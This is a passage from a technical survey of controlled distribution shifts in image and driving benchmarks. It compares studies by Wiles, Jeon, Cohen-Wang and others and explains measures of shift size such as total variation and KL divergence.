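Wiles and colleagues set the strength of a spurious correlation by adding $N$ images from the uncorrelated distribution to an otherwise fully correlated training set. Suppose that 3,000 training images contain only red hearts, green ellipses and blue squares, and that ten more have random colours. A model that looks only at colour gets about 3,003 of the 3,010 training images right, but only a third of the test images. $N$ has to be at least 1, because without exceptions the training set doesn't show whether the task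 is to name the shape or the colour. If the test set contains values of an attribute that are unseen in training, the training set must contain at least two other values of that attribute, so that the model has a chance to learn that the attribute doesn't matter.

Wiles and colleagues treat the three shifts as building blocks. For one label $y^l$ and one nuisance attribute $y^a$, the joint distribution is $p(y^l \mid y^a)\,p(y^a)$. Spurious correlation changes the first factor and the other two shifts change the second, so combining them can produce any shift in these two attributes.

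All three are covariate shifts if the label is clear from the input. A square can be recognised whatever its colour, so the probability of each shape given the image stays the same even though the probability of each shape given the colour changes. If the input is ambiguous, the probability of the label given the input can also change. On Camelyon17, for example, Wiles and colleagues built a spurious correlation by taking healthy patches from three hospitals and tumour patches from the other two. An unclear patch with the staining of a "tumour" hospital is very probably a tumour in that training set, but at test it could easily be healthy.

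Since $p(x \mid y^{1:K})$ is the same in training and test, reweighting the training images to match the test mix of attributes should in principle correct the first two shifts, but not the third, because it goes outside the training support. In the example above, each of the roughly seven images that break the colour rule would count about 300 times. But a neural network can memorise so few images without learning anything about shape.

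### Nineteen methods and no overall winner

Wiles and colleagues compared 19 methods on six image datasets and trained more than 85,000 models. Four of the datasets show simple shapes or toys, and the other two are Camelyon17 and iWildCam from WILDS. The largest network had about 86 million parameters, which is small by current standards. For unseen hospitals and camera locations, they kept the existing WILDS splits, so those two tests are natural shifts described in the framework's terms.

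Earlier work with DomainBed had suggested that nothing clearly beat well-tuned ERM. Wiles and colleagues did find improvements, but the best method depended on the shift. CycleGAN worked best under spurious correlation. It is a generative network that redraws each training image with a randomly chosen value of the nuisance attribute, such as turning a red heart blue, which breaks the link between colour and shape. Pretraining on ImageNet worked best under low-data drift. With unseen values, pretraining and standard augmentation (random crops and colour changes) worked best overall, though pretraining didn't come first on either WILDS dataset. Augmentation or DANN worked best on Camelyon17, and a change of network architecture worked best on iWildCam.

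The choice of attribute mattered as much as the type of shift. Random colour changes were essential on two datasets of coloured objects but harmful on Camelyon17. Wiles and colleagues argue that augmentation helps when it imitates real variation in the data and otherwise wastes the model's capacity. They also swapped the roles of the two attributes in dSprites, so that colour became the label and some shapes were missing from training. Every method then scored close to 100%, although unseen colours had made it hard to identify shapes. A claim that a method is "robust to unseen values" therefore means little unless it names the attribute.

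### Several shifts at once

A new hospital may have both unfamiliar equipment and an unusual mix of patients. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) therefore applied different shifts to different attributes in the same training set. In one dSprites example, each shape has its own colour in training (a spurious correlation), and the background is always orange or green. In the test set, colour is independent of shape, and purple backgrounds appear.

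Jeon and colleagues used five datasets with attribute labels, including CelebA, which contains celebrity photographs annotated with 40 attributes. They took one label and three nuisance attributes from each dataset, which gave 33 single and combined shifts per dataset. They added three WILDS datasets in their natural form, for a total of 168 pairs of training and test data, and evaluated 26 methods and more than 100,000 models.

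Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones. Spurious correlation was the hardest single shift, harder even than the other two together. Adding another shift to it reduced accuracy very little, possibly because a model that relies entirely on the spurious attribute is already close to guessing. These comparisons come mainly from dSprites and CelebA, the only datasets where Jeon and colleagues could keep the training sets the same size. On Shapes3D, another set of computer-drawn objects, the training set had 65 images under spurious correlation and 624 under low-data drift, so the amount of data could explain a difference in accuracy between the two conditions. Jeon and colleagues' low-data drift is also less pure than that of Wiles and colleagues, since the few images with the rare value can have an uneven mix of labels.

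Seven of the 26 methods were ready-made models such as CLIP and GPT-4o, which classified the test images without any training on the source data. They averaged 82% accuracy on the controlled datasets and 32% on the natural ones. The controlled shifts don't apply to these models, because each shift is a difference between the test set and a training set they never used. Their accuracy is therefore the same whichever shift the experimenter builds. The gap between the two averages reflects how well their own, unknown training data prepared them for faces and coloured shapes compared with tissue slides and satellite images.

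### Whether the two studies disagree

Jeon and colleagues concluded that a method that helps with one shift tends to help with others, even if it was designed for only one. Wiles and colleagues had concluded that the best method changes from shift to shift. These conclusions can both be true. If one method adds eight points under spurious correlation and three under low-data drift, and another adds four and six, both methods help with both shifts, but the first is better under spurious correlation and the second is better under low-data drift.

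Jeon and colleagues compare shifts by averaging over five datasets and many choices of attribute, which also hides some of the variation. They give separate results for the three natural datasets, where the best-performing method changes. The table leaves out the ready-made models.

| Dataset | Best method trained from scratch | Best method with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | SagNet, which learns to ignore image style (54.7%) | AutoAugment, a preset mixture of distortions (70.2%) |
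| FMoW | AutoAugment (31.6%) | Plain vision transformer (51.7%) |
| Camelyon17 | L2D, which learns to restyle images (86.3%) | L2D (94.9%) |

Jeon and colleagues report that hand-designed augmentation did best overall on both synthetic and real data. Their evidence for real data is weak. Without pretraining, the four augmentation methods averaged 51.2% on the real datasets, while a small plain network averaged 53.9%. With pretraining, they averaged 68.3%, compared with 67.8% for a medium-sized plain network.

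Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because Wiles and colleagues also averaged over datasets and still found different winners, CycleGAN and pretraining, for spurious correlation and low-data drift. Jeon and colleagues didn't test CycleGAN, and they treated pretraining as a setting to switch on for every method instead of as a competing method. Among the remaining methods, Wiles and colleagues also found that standard augmentation generally helped under all three shifts, so the two studies agree much more than their conclusions suggest. Many of Wiles and colleagues' exceptions also came from two datasets, Camelyon17 and iWildCam, that Jeon and colleagues left out of their comparison between types of shift.

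The small training sets may also contribute to augmentation's advantage. Under spurious correlation, Jeon and colleagues trained on 65 images for Shapes3D and 97 for DeepFashion, a set of clothing photographs, and made 1% of the images counterexamples, or about one image in each set. Augmentation improved accuracy even when training and test data had the same distribution, so some of its advantage probably reflects better learning from few images, which would help under any shift. The evidence is mixed. Jeon and colleagues saw similar trends with training sets up to three times larger, but Wiles and colleagues found that hand-designed augmentation did badly when they shrank their training sets.

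Other work supports the view that rankings depend on the type of shift. *OoD-Bench* (2021) separates correlation shift, which resembles spurious correlation, from diversity shift, in which new features appear. According to a summary of its results in *The Two Dimensions of Worst-case Training and the Integrated Effect* (2022), only a couple of methods beat ERM under each type of shift, and the best method differed between the two. The datasets also differed, however, which could explain the change in ranking. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) avoids that problem by using the same set of gene-prediction problems throughout and varying the share of test data that had shifted in directions absent from training. When that share was zero, the two best methods were ones that protect against shifts seen in training. The ranking changed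 substantially as the share grew.

I therefore expect a method that beats the baseline under one controlled shift to have a fair chance of beating it under another, but I don't expect it to remain the best.

### What pretraining can and cannot repair

Pretraining did well in both studies, but neither explains when it should help. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) propose in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* that this depends on whether a shift stays inside the training support (in-support) or goes beyond it (out-of-support). They argue that pretraining helps a model extrapolate to new kinds of input but doesn't stop it from learning a bias in the data it is fine-tuned on.

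Their argument starts from logistic regression, a classifier that multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that the training inputs vary only within a subspace $W$ of all possible directions, and that the training loss has a minimum. With a suitable step size, gradient descent from initial weights $w_{init}$ then ends at

$$\hat{w} = w^* + \mathrm{proj}_{W^\perp}\, w_{init}$$

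where $w^*$ depends only on the training data and the last term is the part of the initial weights perpendicular to $W$. The reason is that every gradient step is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it can't move the weights in a direction in which no training input extends. If all training photographs are taken by day, a feature that is active only at night keeps whatever weight it had at the start. Pretraining can supply a sensible value for that weight. If the training data instead contain a misleading feature, such as a colour that goes with the label, the data determine its weight completely and the starting point makes no difference.

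Neural networks don't satisfy the conditions of this theorem, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea on four altered versions of ImageNet. Two of the shifts were in-support. In one, half of the training images had a tint specific to their class and the rest a random tint, while all test images had random tints. In the other, common and rare classes swapped frequencies at test. Of the two out-of-support shifts, one added tints that were absent from training and the other turned the test images upside down.

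They measured effective robustness, which is how much better a model does on shifted data than its ordinary accuracy predicts. The prediction comes from models trained from scratch:

$$\mathrm{ER}(M) = \mathrm{Acc}_{shift}(M) - \Phi\big(\hat{a}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_{ref}(M)) + \hat{b}\big)$$

$\mathrm{Acc}_{ref}$ and $\mathrm{Acc}_{shift}$ are accuracy on the training distribution and on the shifted one. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which makes the relation between the two accuracies close to a straight line with slope $\hat{a}$ and intercept $\hat{b}$. If models trained from scratch that get 80% on the training distribution typically get 60% on the shifted one, a pretrained model that gets 80% and 68% has an effective robustness of eight percentage points.

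Fine-tuned versions of two pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on both out-of-support shifts and almost none on the in-support ones, except that pretraining helped somewhat when 90% of the training images had their class's tint. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that randomly tinted images were then so rare that the shift was almost out-of-support, and that the pretrained models extrapolated better from the few available.

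This exception may explain why pretraining also helped under spurious correlation in the two larger studies, where counterexamples were often very rare. The difference in measures probably matters too. Wiles and colleagues and Jeon and colleagues report test accuracy, which rises if pretraining makes a model better at the task overall. Effective robustness subtracts that general improvement. A practitioner who only wants higher accuracy on the new data may still benefit from pretraining under an in-support shift, but shouldn't expect it to remove the model's reliance on the spurious attribute.

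Correcting the training data can remove a model's reliance on a misleading attribute. In CelebA, 24% of women are blond but only 2% of men, so a model trained to detect blond hair tends to use gender as a clue. Fine-tuning CLIP on the full dataset gave little effective robustness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took photographs of women and used an image-editing model to make a copy of each with the opposite hair colour, so the two classes differed only in hair colour. Fine-tuning CLIP on just 64 of these images gave high accuracy and high effective robustness. Models trained from scratch on such data needed far more images to reach similar accuracy. Pretraining also helped CLIP apply what it had learned from women to men, who did not appear in the 64 images.

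### Shifts from an image generator

Attribute labels are expensive, and most datasets have few of them. Jeon and colleagues tried two substitutes on CelebA. In one, they added noise, snow or distortion to some photographs and treated each corruption as an attribute. In the other, they sorted photographs into six clusters by their features in a pretrained network.

In *Control+Shift*, Friedman and Chowers (2024) build a shift without attribute labels. Their image generator converts a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into a picture, and the same code always gives the same picture. They assume that different codes give different pictures and that a small change in the code makes a small change in the picture. They draw codes from one region of the latent space to make a training set and from another region to make a test set. The overlap between the regions then determines the overlap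 between the sets of possible pictures.

They made three kinds of shift in imitations of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and of ten ImageNet classes. In the "overlap" shift, the training codes cover half of a sphere and the test codes cover a rotated half. In the "extend" shift, the test region grows beyond the training half. In the "truncation" shift, the test codes lie further from the centre than the training codes. An angle or a distance sets how severe each shift is.

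Accuracy fell under all three shifts, even where people would barely notice a difference between the pictures. Augmentation reduced the fall, but a drop of around 10% remained. In the overlap shift, doubling the number of training images from the same region made almost no difference, but training on images from the whole latent space removed the drop. If the shifted pictures were harder to classify, the model trained on the whole space should have done worse on them too, so this result is also a check on difficulty, much like the locally trained model in Calderon and colleagues' target drop.

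The disadvantage is that regions of latent space aren't labelled. An experimenter can tell how far the codes moved but not whether the pictures changed in lighting, pose or background, so the result doesn't indicate what to fix. Friedman and Chowers also assume that the correct labels don't change, which depends on the generator still producing recognisable objects. They mostly left out the ImageNet pictures generated at the largest truncation setting because the artefacts were so strong.

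### What the list of attributes leaves out

The framework controls only the attributes on the experimenter's list. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a gender classifier trained on older women and younger men. The experimenter has set the link between age and gender, but skin tone, which nobody has balanced, may also differ between the two groups. Synthetic shapes largely avoid this problem because the experimenter knows every attribute used to draw them. Image editing can introduce uncontrolled differences. The model that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used to change hair colour often changed skin tone and eye colour too, so they kept only the changes inside the hair region.

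A single attribute can also combine many factors, as "hospital" does in Camelyon17. Withholding a hospital is therefore nominally a controlled shift, but it has the same confounds as any natural shift between hospitals.

The assumption that $p(x \mid y^{1:K})$ stays constant can fail even when the listed attributes are perfectly balanced. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) demonstrates this with Waterbirds, a dataset whose attributes are bird type (waterbird or landbird) and background (water or land). In a modified version, the waterbirds on land are all waterfowl in training and all seabirds at test. An experimenter who checked only the two attributes would find no shift within this group, even though the birds look different. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*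 (2025) uses the term "mechanism shift" for a change in what inputs with a given label look like, rather than in how common each group is. The framework of Wiles and colleagues covers such a change only if the experimenter lists the attribute behind it, in this case the kind of waterbird.

Listing more attributes helps, and newer datasets label more of them. *Face4FairShifts* (2025), for example, annotates faces with 15 attributes across several visual styles. But each added attribute at least doubles the number of combinations, and a balanced test set needs images of every one. Fifteen attributes give at least 32,768 combinations. Jeon and colleagues used only four of CelebA's 40 attributes because the other combinations had too few photographs.

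## Setting the size of a shift and tracing the response

Splitting data by attributes lets an experimenter choose what changes between training and test, and by how much. For example, the experimenter can make 60%, 80% or 95% of the hearts in a training set red. Repeating the test at several sizes of shift gives a response curve, which shows how a model's score depends on the size. Drawing the curve requires a scale for size, and no single scale suits every shift.

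### Total variation distance and its bound

The total variation distance between a training distribution $p$ and a test distribution $q$ is half the summed absolute difference between them:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_z |p(z) - q(z)|$$

Here $z$ is a case, meaning an input together with its label. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no case in common. If a coin flip decides which distribution a case comes from, the best possible guesser identifies the source with probability $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$. *OoD-Bench* proves the same limit for a neural network that learns to tell two datasets apart. A network that is right 90% of the time on fresh cases therefore shows that the distance is at least about 0.8.

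Total variation limits how much a model's risk can change. Let $L(z)$ be the loss of a fixed model on case $z$, and suppose that it always lies between 0 and $B$. Then

$$R_q - R_p = \sum_z \big(q(z) - p(z)\big)\,L(z)$$

Some cases are more common at test and others are more common in training. Both distributions add up to one, so the probability that some cases gain equals the probability that the others lose, and each amount equals TV. The risk rises most if the loss is $B$ on every case that became more common and 0 on every case that became rarer. The rise is then exactly $B$ times the distance. Swapping the two losses gives the largest possible fall, so

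$$|R_q - R_p| \le B\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$$

With the 0-1 loss, $B$ is 1, and accuracy can't change by more than the distance itself.

For example, a classifier might have to tell hearts from squares. In training, 95% of the images show either a red heart or a blue square. In the test set, all four combinations of shape and colour are equally common.

| Case | Share of training set | Share of test set | Absolute difference |
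|---|---|---|---|
| Red heart | 47.5% | 25% | 22.5 points |
| Blue square | 47.5% | 25% | 22.5 points |
| Blue heart | 2.5% | 25% | 22.5 points |
| Red square | 2.5% | 25% | 22.5 points |

The differences add up to 90 points, so the distance is 0.45. A classifier that answers "heart" whenever it detects red gets 95% right in training and 50% at test, which is the largest fall the bound allows. A classifier that uses shape gets everything right in both. One that answers "square" for red improves from 5% to 50%. The size of the shift limits how far accuracy can fall, but the actual change depends on what each classifier learned.

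The table is enough to calculate the distance if red hearts look the same in training and test, as Wiles and colleagues assume in their framework. If the hearts' appearance also changes, the true distance may be larger than 0.45.

The bound also works when part of the test set is new. If a third of the test images are green and the rest follow the training distribution, the distance is one third, so a classifier that gets every green image wrong loses at most 33 points of accuracy. But if all the test images are green, the distance is 1, and the bound allows accuracy to change by up to 100 points, which is true of any shift. The distance would also be 1 if the test images were in slightly darker shades of red and blue that never occur in training. Total variation measures how much probability has moved but not how far, so it can't distinguish a slight change of colour from a complete one.

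### Other scales for size

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_z q(z)\log\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}$, is another common measure. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) use it in *TAFFY* to give different types of shift the same size. TAFFY is a model that predicts labels in a table from labelled rows in its context, and its training tables mix rows from several shifted versions of one synthetic process. To make a shifted version, they draw a pool of rows and resample it with weights proportional to $\exp(\tau s)$, where $s$ is a score for each row. A score that depends only on the label changes the mix of labels, while one that depends on how close the row's features are to a random point changes the mix of inputs. They also weight rows separately within each class, which changes the features of each class but keeps the class proportions fixed. With $\tau = 0$ nothing changes,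 and the divergence grows with $\tau$, so a simple search finds the value that gives a divergence of 0.1. A shift of this size changes an even split between two labels to about 72 to 28, which is a total variation distance of 0.22.

Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, connects the two scales. A divergence of 0.1 therefore can't change accuracy by more than about 22 points. The divergence depends on which distribution comes first. In the example with hearts and squares, it is 0.83 for test relative to training and 0.49 the other way round. The divergence of test relative to training is infinite if the test set contains any kind of case that training could never produce. Resampling an existing pool avoids this because it can't create new cases.

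*OoD-Bench* describes size with two numbers instead of one. Both concern features that don't determine the label, such as colour or background:

$$D_{div} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz \qquad D_{cor} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\,dz$$

In these formulas, $z$ is a feature rather than a whole case. $\mathcal{S}$ contains the features that occur only in training or only at test, and $\mathcal{T}$ contains those that occur in both. Diversity shift, $D_{div}$, measures how much is new or missing at test. Correlation shift, $D_{cor}$, measures how much the relation between shared features and labels has changed. The square root in its formula gives little weight to features that are rare in training or at test. For the hearts and squares, diversity shift is 0 and correlation shift is 0.45, the same as the total variation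 distance. If every test image had a new colour, diversity shift would be 1 and correlation shift would be 0.

A shared colour can also become more common while its relation to the label stays the same. Neither number measures this change, so they miss low-data drift, one of the three attribute shifts described by Wiles and colleagues. The exception is a colour so rare in training that it is estimated to be absent.

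Real images don't come with a list of features, so *OoD-Bench* trains a network to tell training images from test images and uses the network's internal features instead. The estimates behaved as expected on handwritten digits coloured red and green, where the training correlation between colour and digit was 0.1. As the test correlation rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the estimated correlation shift rose from 0 to 0.67 and the estimated diversity shift stayed at 0. The earth mover's distance, a general measure of how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another, rose only from 0.06 to 0.08.

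*OoD-Bench* also warns that a larger value doesn't mean a harder problem. The two numbers are meant to indicate which training methods are likely to do well. However, VREx and GroupDRO, the two methods that beat ERM overall under correlation shift, gained much of their advantage on the coloured digits. No method beat ERM by much on the two more realistic datasets with that shift.

### Distances between sets of photographs

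In *MetaShift*, Liang and Zou (2022) measure the distance between sets of real photographs. They sorted images from Visual Genome, where people have labelled the objects in each image, into 12,868 sets such as "cat with sink" and "cat with fence". They link two sets of cat photographs that share many images, with a strength equal to the number of shared images divided by the size of the smaller set. Spectral embedding, a standard technique, then turns each set into a point so that strongly linked sets lie close together. The size of the shift is the distance between two points.

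In one experiment, a classifier had to tell cats from dogs. The test set was 129 photographs of dogs with shelves. The training set had 400 images, with the cats on sofas and beds. Only the training dogs changed. The last column gives the result for the best of four methods designed to cope with shift.

| Training dogs pictured with | Distance to test dogs | ERM accuracy | Best of four other methods |
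|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinets and beds | 0.44 | 84.4% | 83.7% |
| Bags and boxes | 0.71 | 60.5% | About 62% |
| Benches and bikes | 1.12 | 35.7% | 48.1% |
| Boats and surfboards | 1.43 | 24.0% | 34.1% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so ERM did worse than guessing at the two largest distances. This is probably because the training cats were all indoors and these training dogs mostly weren't, so the model associated a shelf in the background with cats. The distance doesn't include this effect because it compares dogs only with dogs. Part of the steep fall may therefore come from a spurious correlation that grew with the distance.

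Liang and Zou ran three more tasks of the same kind and concluded that ERM is best when the shift is moderate. ERM came first at the smallest distance in all four tasks, but it beat the next method by only one to three photographs each time. At each of the twelve larger distances, at least one other method beat ERM, though the best method varied. Even if all the methods were equally good, the best of four would be likely to beat a single one by chance, so the evidence that ERM falls behind is also weaker than it looks.

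Because the test photographs never change in this design, a lower score can't mean that the test became harder, which was the main confound in comparisons between datasets. But each distance involves a newly trained model, and the total variation bound applies to a fixed model, so it can't limit the difference between two points on such a curve. If an experimenter instead keeps the model and changes the test data, the bound applies again, but the test may become harder for any model as the shift grows.

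### Falls between neighbouring levels

For many shifts, experimenters can order test sets by the size of the shift without measuring distances between them. More noise is a larger shift than less noise, and a rotation of 40 degrees is larger than one of 20. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think*, used this kind of ordering to study how quickly performance falls as a shift grows.

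The main dataset contains handwritten digits with random noise added to each pixel. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the standard deviation of the noise takes ten evenly spaced values from 0.08 to 0.8. Total variation would be of little use for measuring these shifts because the distance between any two noise levels is close to 1. A program could identify the level almost perfectly from the spread of pixel values in the blank background.

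They trained a small network (about 370,000 parameters) and larger ones, including ResNet-50 (about 25 million), on clean digits and digits with the mildest noise. They used ERM and more than 20 methods designed for shift, training 20 models with each. For each method, the table gives the average accuracy of the three models that did best at level 4.

| Network and method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
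|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ERM | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |
| Small network, VREx | 90.1% | 74.3% | 53.4% |
| Small network, Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| Small network, CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| ResNet-50, ERM | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50, VREx | 64.6% | 32.1% | 17.4% |

The small network trained with ERM lost 30 points with one step of noise. ResNet-50 with ERM classified nearly all the digits correctly at level 4, but little more than half two steps later. VREx did far better than ERM on the small network but far worse on ResNet-50.

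CAD, which trains a network to hide which domain an image came from, scored highest among these small networks at level 4. Mixup, which trains on blends of images, was less than a point behind. That difference is within the variation between models, so the two methods were practically tied. Mixup led by more than five points at level 5 and by more than ten at level 6. Testing only at level 4 would have given no reason to expect the large gap at level 6.

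Li and colleagues' method of choosing models makes the falls in accuracy somewhat steeper, because it favours models that do unusually well at level 4. But the digits at level 5 can't have become unreadable, since the Mixup networks still recognised 84% of them. Most of the ERM network's loss of accuracy must therefore come from how it classifies digits.

Heat maps of which parts of an image affect a model's answer suggest a reason. Li and colleagues compared an ERM model with a CAD model, both chosen for their accuracy at the noisiest level. Both were highly accurate on clean digits, but the ERM model relied on small local details, while the CAD model relied more on the digit's overall shape. Noise destroys local details first. While those details remain, a model that relies on them can do as well as any other, but its score falls sharply once they become unreliable. The level at which this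 happens depends on the task and the type of shift, so a test at a single level can easily fall on either side of it.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they altered CIFAR-10 photographs to imitate low light, reducing the brightness and adding more of the grain that cameras produce in the dark. Larger networks and additional training levels reduced the drops in performance but did not eliminate them.

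### Training on strong shifts

*Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* tests whether collecting data under the strongest expected shift also prepares a model for milder shifts, by training on clean images together with images from one shifted level.

Models trained on strong noise also coped with all the milder levels. For digits rotated by 10 to 80 degrees, training on strong rotations gave limited protection against moderate ones, and at the mildest rotations these models could do worse than models trained only on upright digits. For low-light photographs, the result depended on the level used in training. Adding level 5 images to the clean training images protected against the milder levels, but adding level 10 images instead made performance on those levels significantly worse and even reduced accuracy on clean photographs.

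A likely reason is that features a network can detect under heavy noise are also detectable under light noise. The same isn't true of rotation. The strokes of a 7 turned by 80 degrees don't match those of a 7 turned by 30, and a network can learn upright and strongly rotated digits as separate patterns without learning how rotation changes a digit. So even when the levels of a shift are in the right order, training on both ends may not prepare a network for the levels in between. For shifts like rotation, the training data may need to include the levels at which the model has to work.

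### Pretrained models and slight noise

The same experiments also tested pretrained networks, including CLIP, by keeping their features fixed and training only a final linear classifier for the new task on clean images. CLIP then recognised clean digits as well as a network trained from scratch, but with slight noise its ResNet-50 version fell more than 40 points behind. The gap kept widening up to moderate noise levels.

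With rotated digits, the pretrained networks were only slightly worse under mild and moderate rotations and much better under strong ones. Li and colleagues suggest that this kind of noise is very rare in the pretraining data and rotation is more common. If so, pretraining may help with shifts beyond the training support, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues found, only if the pretraining data contained something similar. The comparison isn't exact, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks, whereas a fixed set of features gives the classifier no chance to adapt. Adding mildly noisy digits to the training data made the pretrained networks much more robust in some cases.

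On photographs of 15 bird species with noise or reduced resolution, networks pretrained on ImageNet were generally more robust than CLIP, and the gap widened as the shift grew. This result is harder to interpret because the photographs come from ImageNet, from which those networks had already learned to name these species.

### Generated images of rising severity

Pixel noise is easy to adjust but looks little like the changes that outdoor conditions cause in images. Real photographs of snow or fog show these changes, but they usually indicate only that a shift is present, not how large it is. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) generate images in which a realistic shift grows gradually.

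They start with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, and train a small set of weight changes $\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$ that pushes its images of, say, a fox towards a fox in heavy snow. They then add these changes to the original weights $\theta$ with an adjustable scale $s$:

$$\theta^* = \theta + s\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

At $s = 0$ the fox has no added snow, and a larger $s$ should add more. The changes apply only during the last 75% of the generation steps, so the fox's position and outline stay roughly the same. Dünkel and colleagues did this for 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts: eight styles, such as cartoon or tattoo, and six weather conditions. Their benchmark has 192,168 images at six scales from 0 to 2.5, and they tested more than 40 classifiers on it.

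Because the scale is gradual, it is possible to measure a failure point, the smallest scale at which a classifier gets a particular image wrong. Failures accumulated gradually with snow, but many classifiers failed abruptly around a scale of 1.5 with the cartoon style, possibly because "comic book" is itself an ImageNet class and the images had started to look like one. In the painting style, a standard vision transformer did better than the other architectures at a low scale and worse at high scales, whereas rankings in the cartoon style stayed the same at every scale.

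Accuracy averaged over all 14 shifts also shows reversals:

| Classifier | Scale 0 | Scale 1 | Scale 1.5 | Scale 2 | Scale 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | 93% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 79% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 91% | 89% | 85% | 80% | 72% |
| DeiT-B (transformer) | 90% | 89% | 87% | 83% | 76% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 87% | 88% | 87% | 86% | 81% |

ResNet-50 is one point above DeiT-B without any shift and four points below it at the largest scale. Over the same range, CLIP goes from last of the four models to first. A test at one severity gives a single point on each curve, so its ranking holds at other severities only if the curves don't cross in between. Crossings are common because accuracy on easy images and the rate at which accuracy falls are separate properties of a model. Fine-tuning on ImageNet photographs can raise accuracy on easy images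 without slowing the fall.

Even after averaging over severities, the ranking of the classifiers depends on which severities are included. Over the scales 0, 0.5 and 1, ResNet-50 averages 90% and CLIP about 88%. Over all six scales, ResNet-50 averages about 85% and CLIP 86%. Somebody choosing a classifier needs the part of the curve that matches the weather they expect, which is the left side for occasional light snow and the right side for blizzards.

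CLIP's result may be too favourable. At large scales the generator sometimes produces pictures that no longer show the intended object, so Dünkel and colleagues used an automatic filter to remove suspicious images. The filter relies partly on CLIP's measure of how well a picture matches its class, so it was more likely to remove pictures that CLIP would have misclassified. The reversal between ResNet-50 and DeiT-B doesn't depend on this, since neither model was part of the filter.

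The scale is also only an approximate measure of severity. Raising it by 0.5 made the intended shift stronger in 73% of cases, again as measured by CLIP. People could clearly identify the shift in 24% of the images at scale 1, 49% at 1.5, 76% at 2 and 84% at 2.5, so equal steps on the scale don't change the appearance equally. The generator can also change other things when it adds snow, because it learned from photographs in which snow appears with particular backgrounds and lighting. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that a failure can't always be attributed to the intended shift.

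They compared their generated weather with real weather from *OOD-CV* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of real images of ten kinds of object, labelled separately for shifts in pose, shape, texture, context and weather. A ResNet-50 trained on OOD-CV's training images stayed at around 95% accuracy on generated weather up to a scale of 1.5 and began to decline at 2. On the 500 real weather images it scored 68.4%, lower than on the generated images at any scale up to 3.

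Dünkel and colleagues think part of the fall occurs because the real images also differ in quality, size and noise. Some objects in the real images are partly hidden or cut off by the edge of the picture, which supports this explanation. But the generated images may also be too easy, because the generator tends to produce clear objects and the filter removes some difficult pictures along with the faulty ones. The comparison can't separate the two explanations. It is also imprecise for individual kinds of weather, since only 24 of the real images show fog.

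### Withholding the extremes of a driving dataset

Neither a generator nor added noise is necessary if a dataset already contains mild and extreme cases. *ControlledShifts* scores about 45,000 recorded traffic scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and withholds an unusual 15% for testing. It does this in three ways:

- One split ranks scenarios by the number of nearby road users who don't affect the vehicle's decisions. It tests on the scenarios with the most of them, after deleting them from the recording.
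- Another ranks scenarios by how much risk the vehicle faces and tests on the riskiest.
- The last groups scenarios by road layout and tests on layouts that differ most clearly from the rest.

Four prediction models and a naive one, which uses only the vehicle's own past movement, were trained on each split and, as a control, on a random split with no shift. In the control, the final position error was on average 0.6% higher on the test data than on the validation data. Under the three shifts, it was 21%, 11% and 13% higher. The effect of a shift also depended on the error measure. Predicted collisions rose by 26% on the risky scenarios but fell by 22% on the scenarios with deleted road users, because there were fewer road users to collide with.

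*ControlledShifts* then scores each model on quality and stability. Quality compares the model's errors with those of the naive model on the same split, while stability compares them with the model's own errors under the random split. Higher scores are better for both, and the table gives averages over the three shifts.

| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
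| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive model | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The rankings by stability and by accuracy are close to opposites. The naive model is the most stable and by far the worst at predicting. Under the first shift, its final position error grew by 12%, from 11.4 to 12.8 metres. Wayformer's grew by 21%, but only from 2.4 to 2.9 metres. Measuring only the relative change makes a poor model look robust because its errors were already large, so a response curve should show the scores themselves as well as the change.

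Each of the three splits tests only one size of shift. An experimenter could use the risk scores to test several sizes by withholding the riskiest 5%, 15% or 30% of scenarios and comparing the results. Total variation distance couldn't rank these shifts by size, because training and test scenarios never share a risk score, so the distance is always 1.

The withheld scenarios can also be easier or harder in themselves. On the unusual road layouts, which are mostly long straight roads, the naive model's final position error fell by 5%, while the errors of the other four models rose by 8% to 37%. These layouts are probably easier to drive, so the rise may understate how much those four models lost by never training on them. The risky scenarios may be harder, in which case a rise in error there would overstate the loss. Training each model on a random sample of all scenarios, and testing it on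 the same withheld 15% with any overlap removed, would show how much of the change comes from the shift.

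## Training language models from scratch on symbolic tasks

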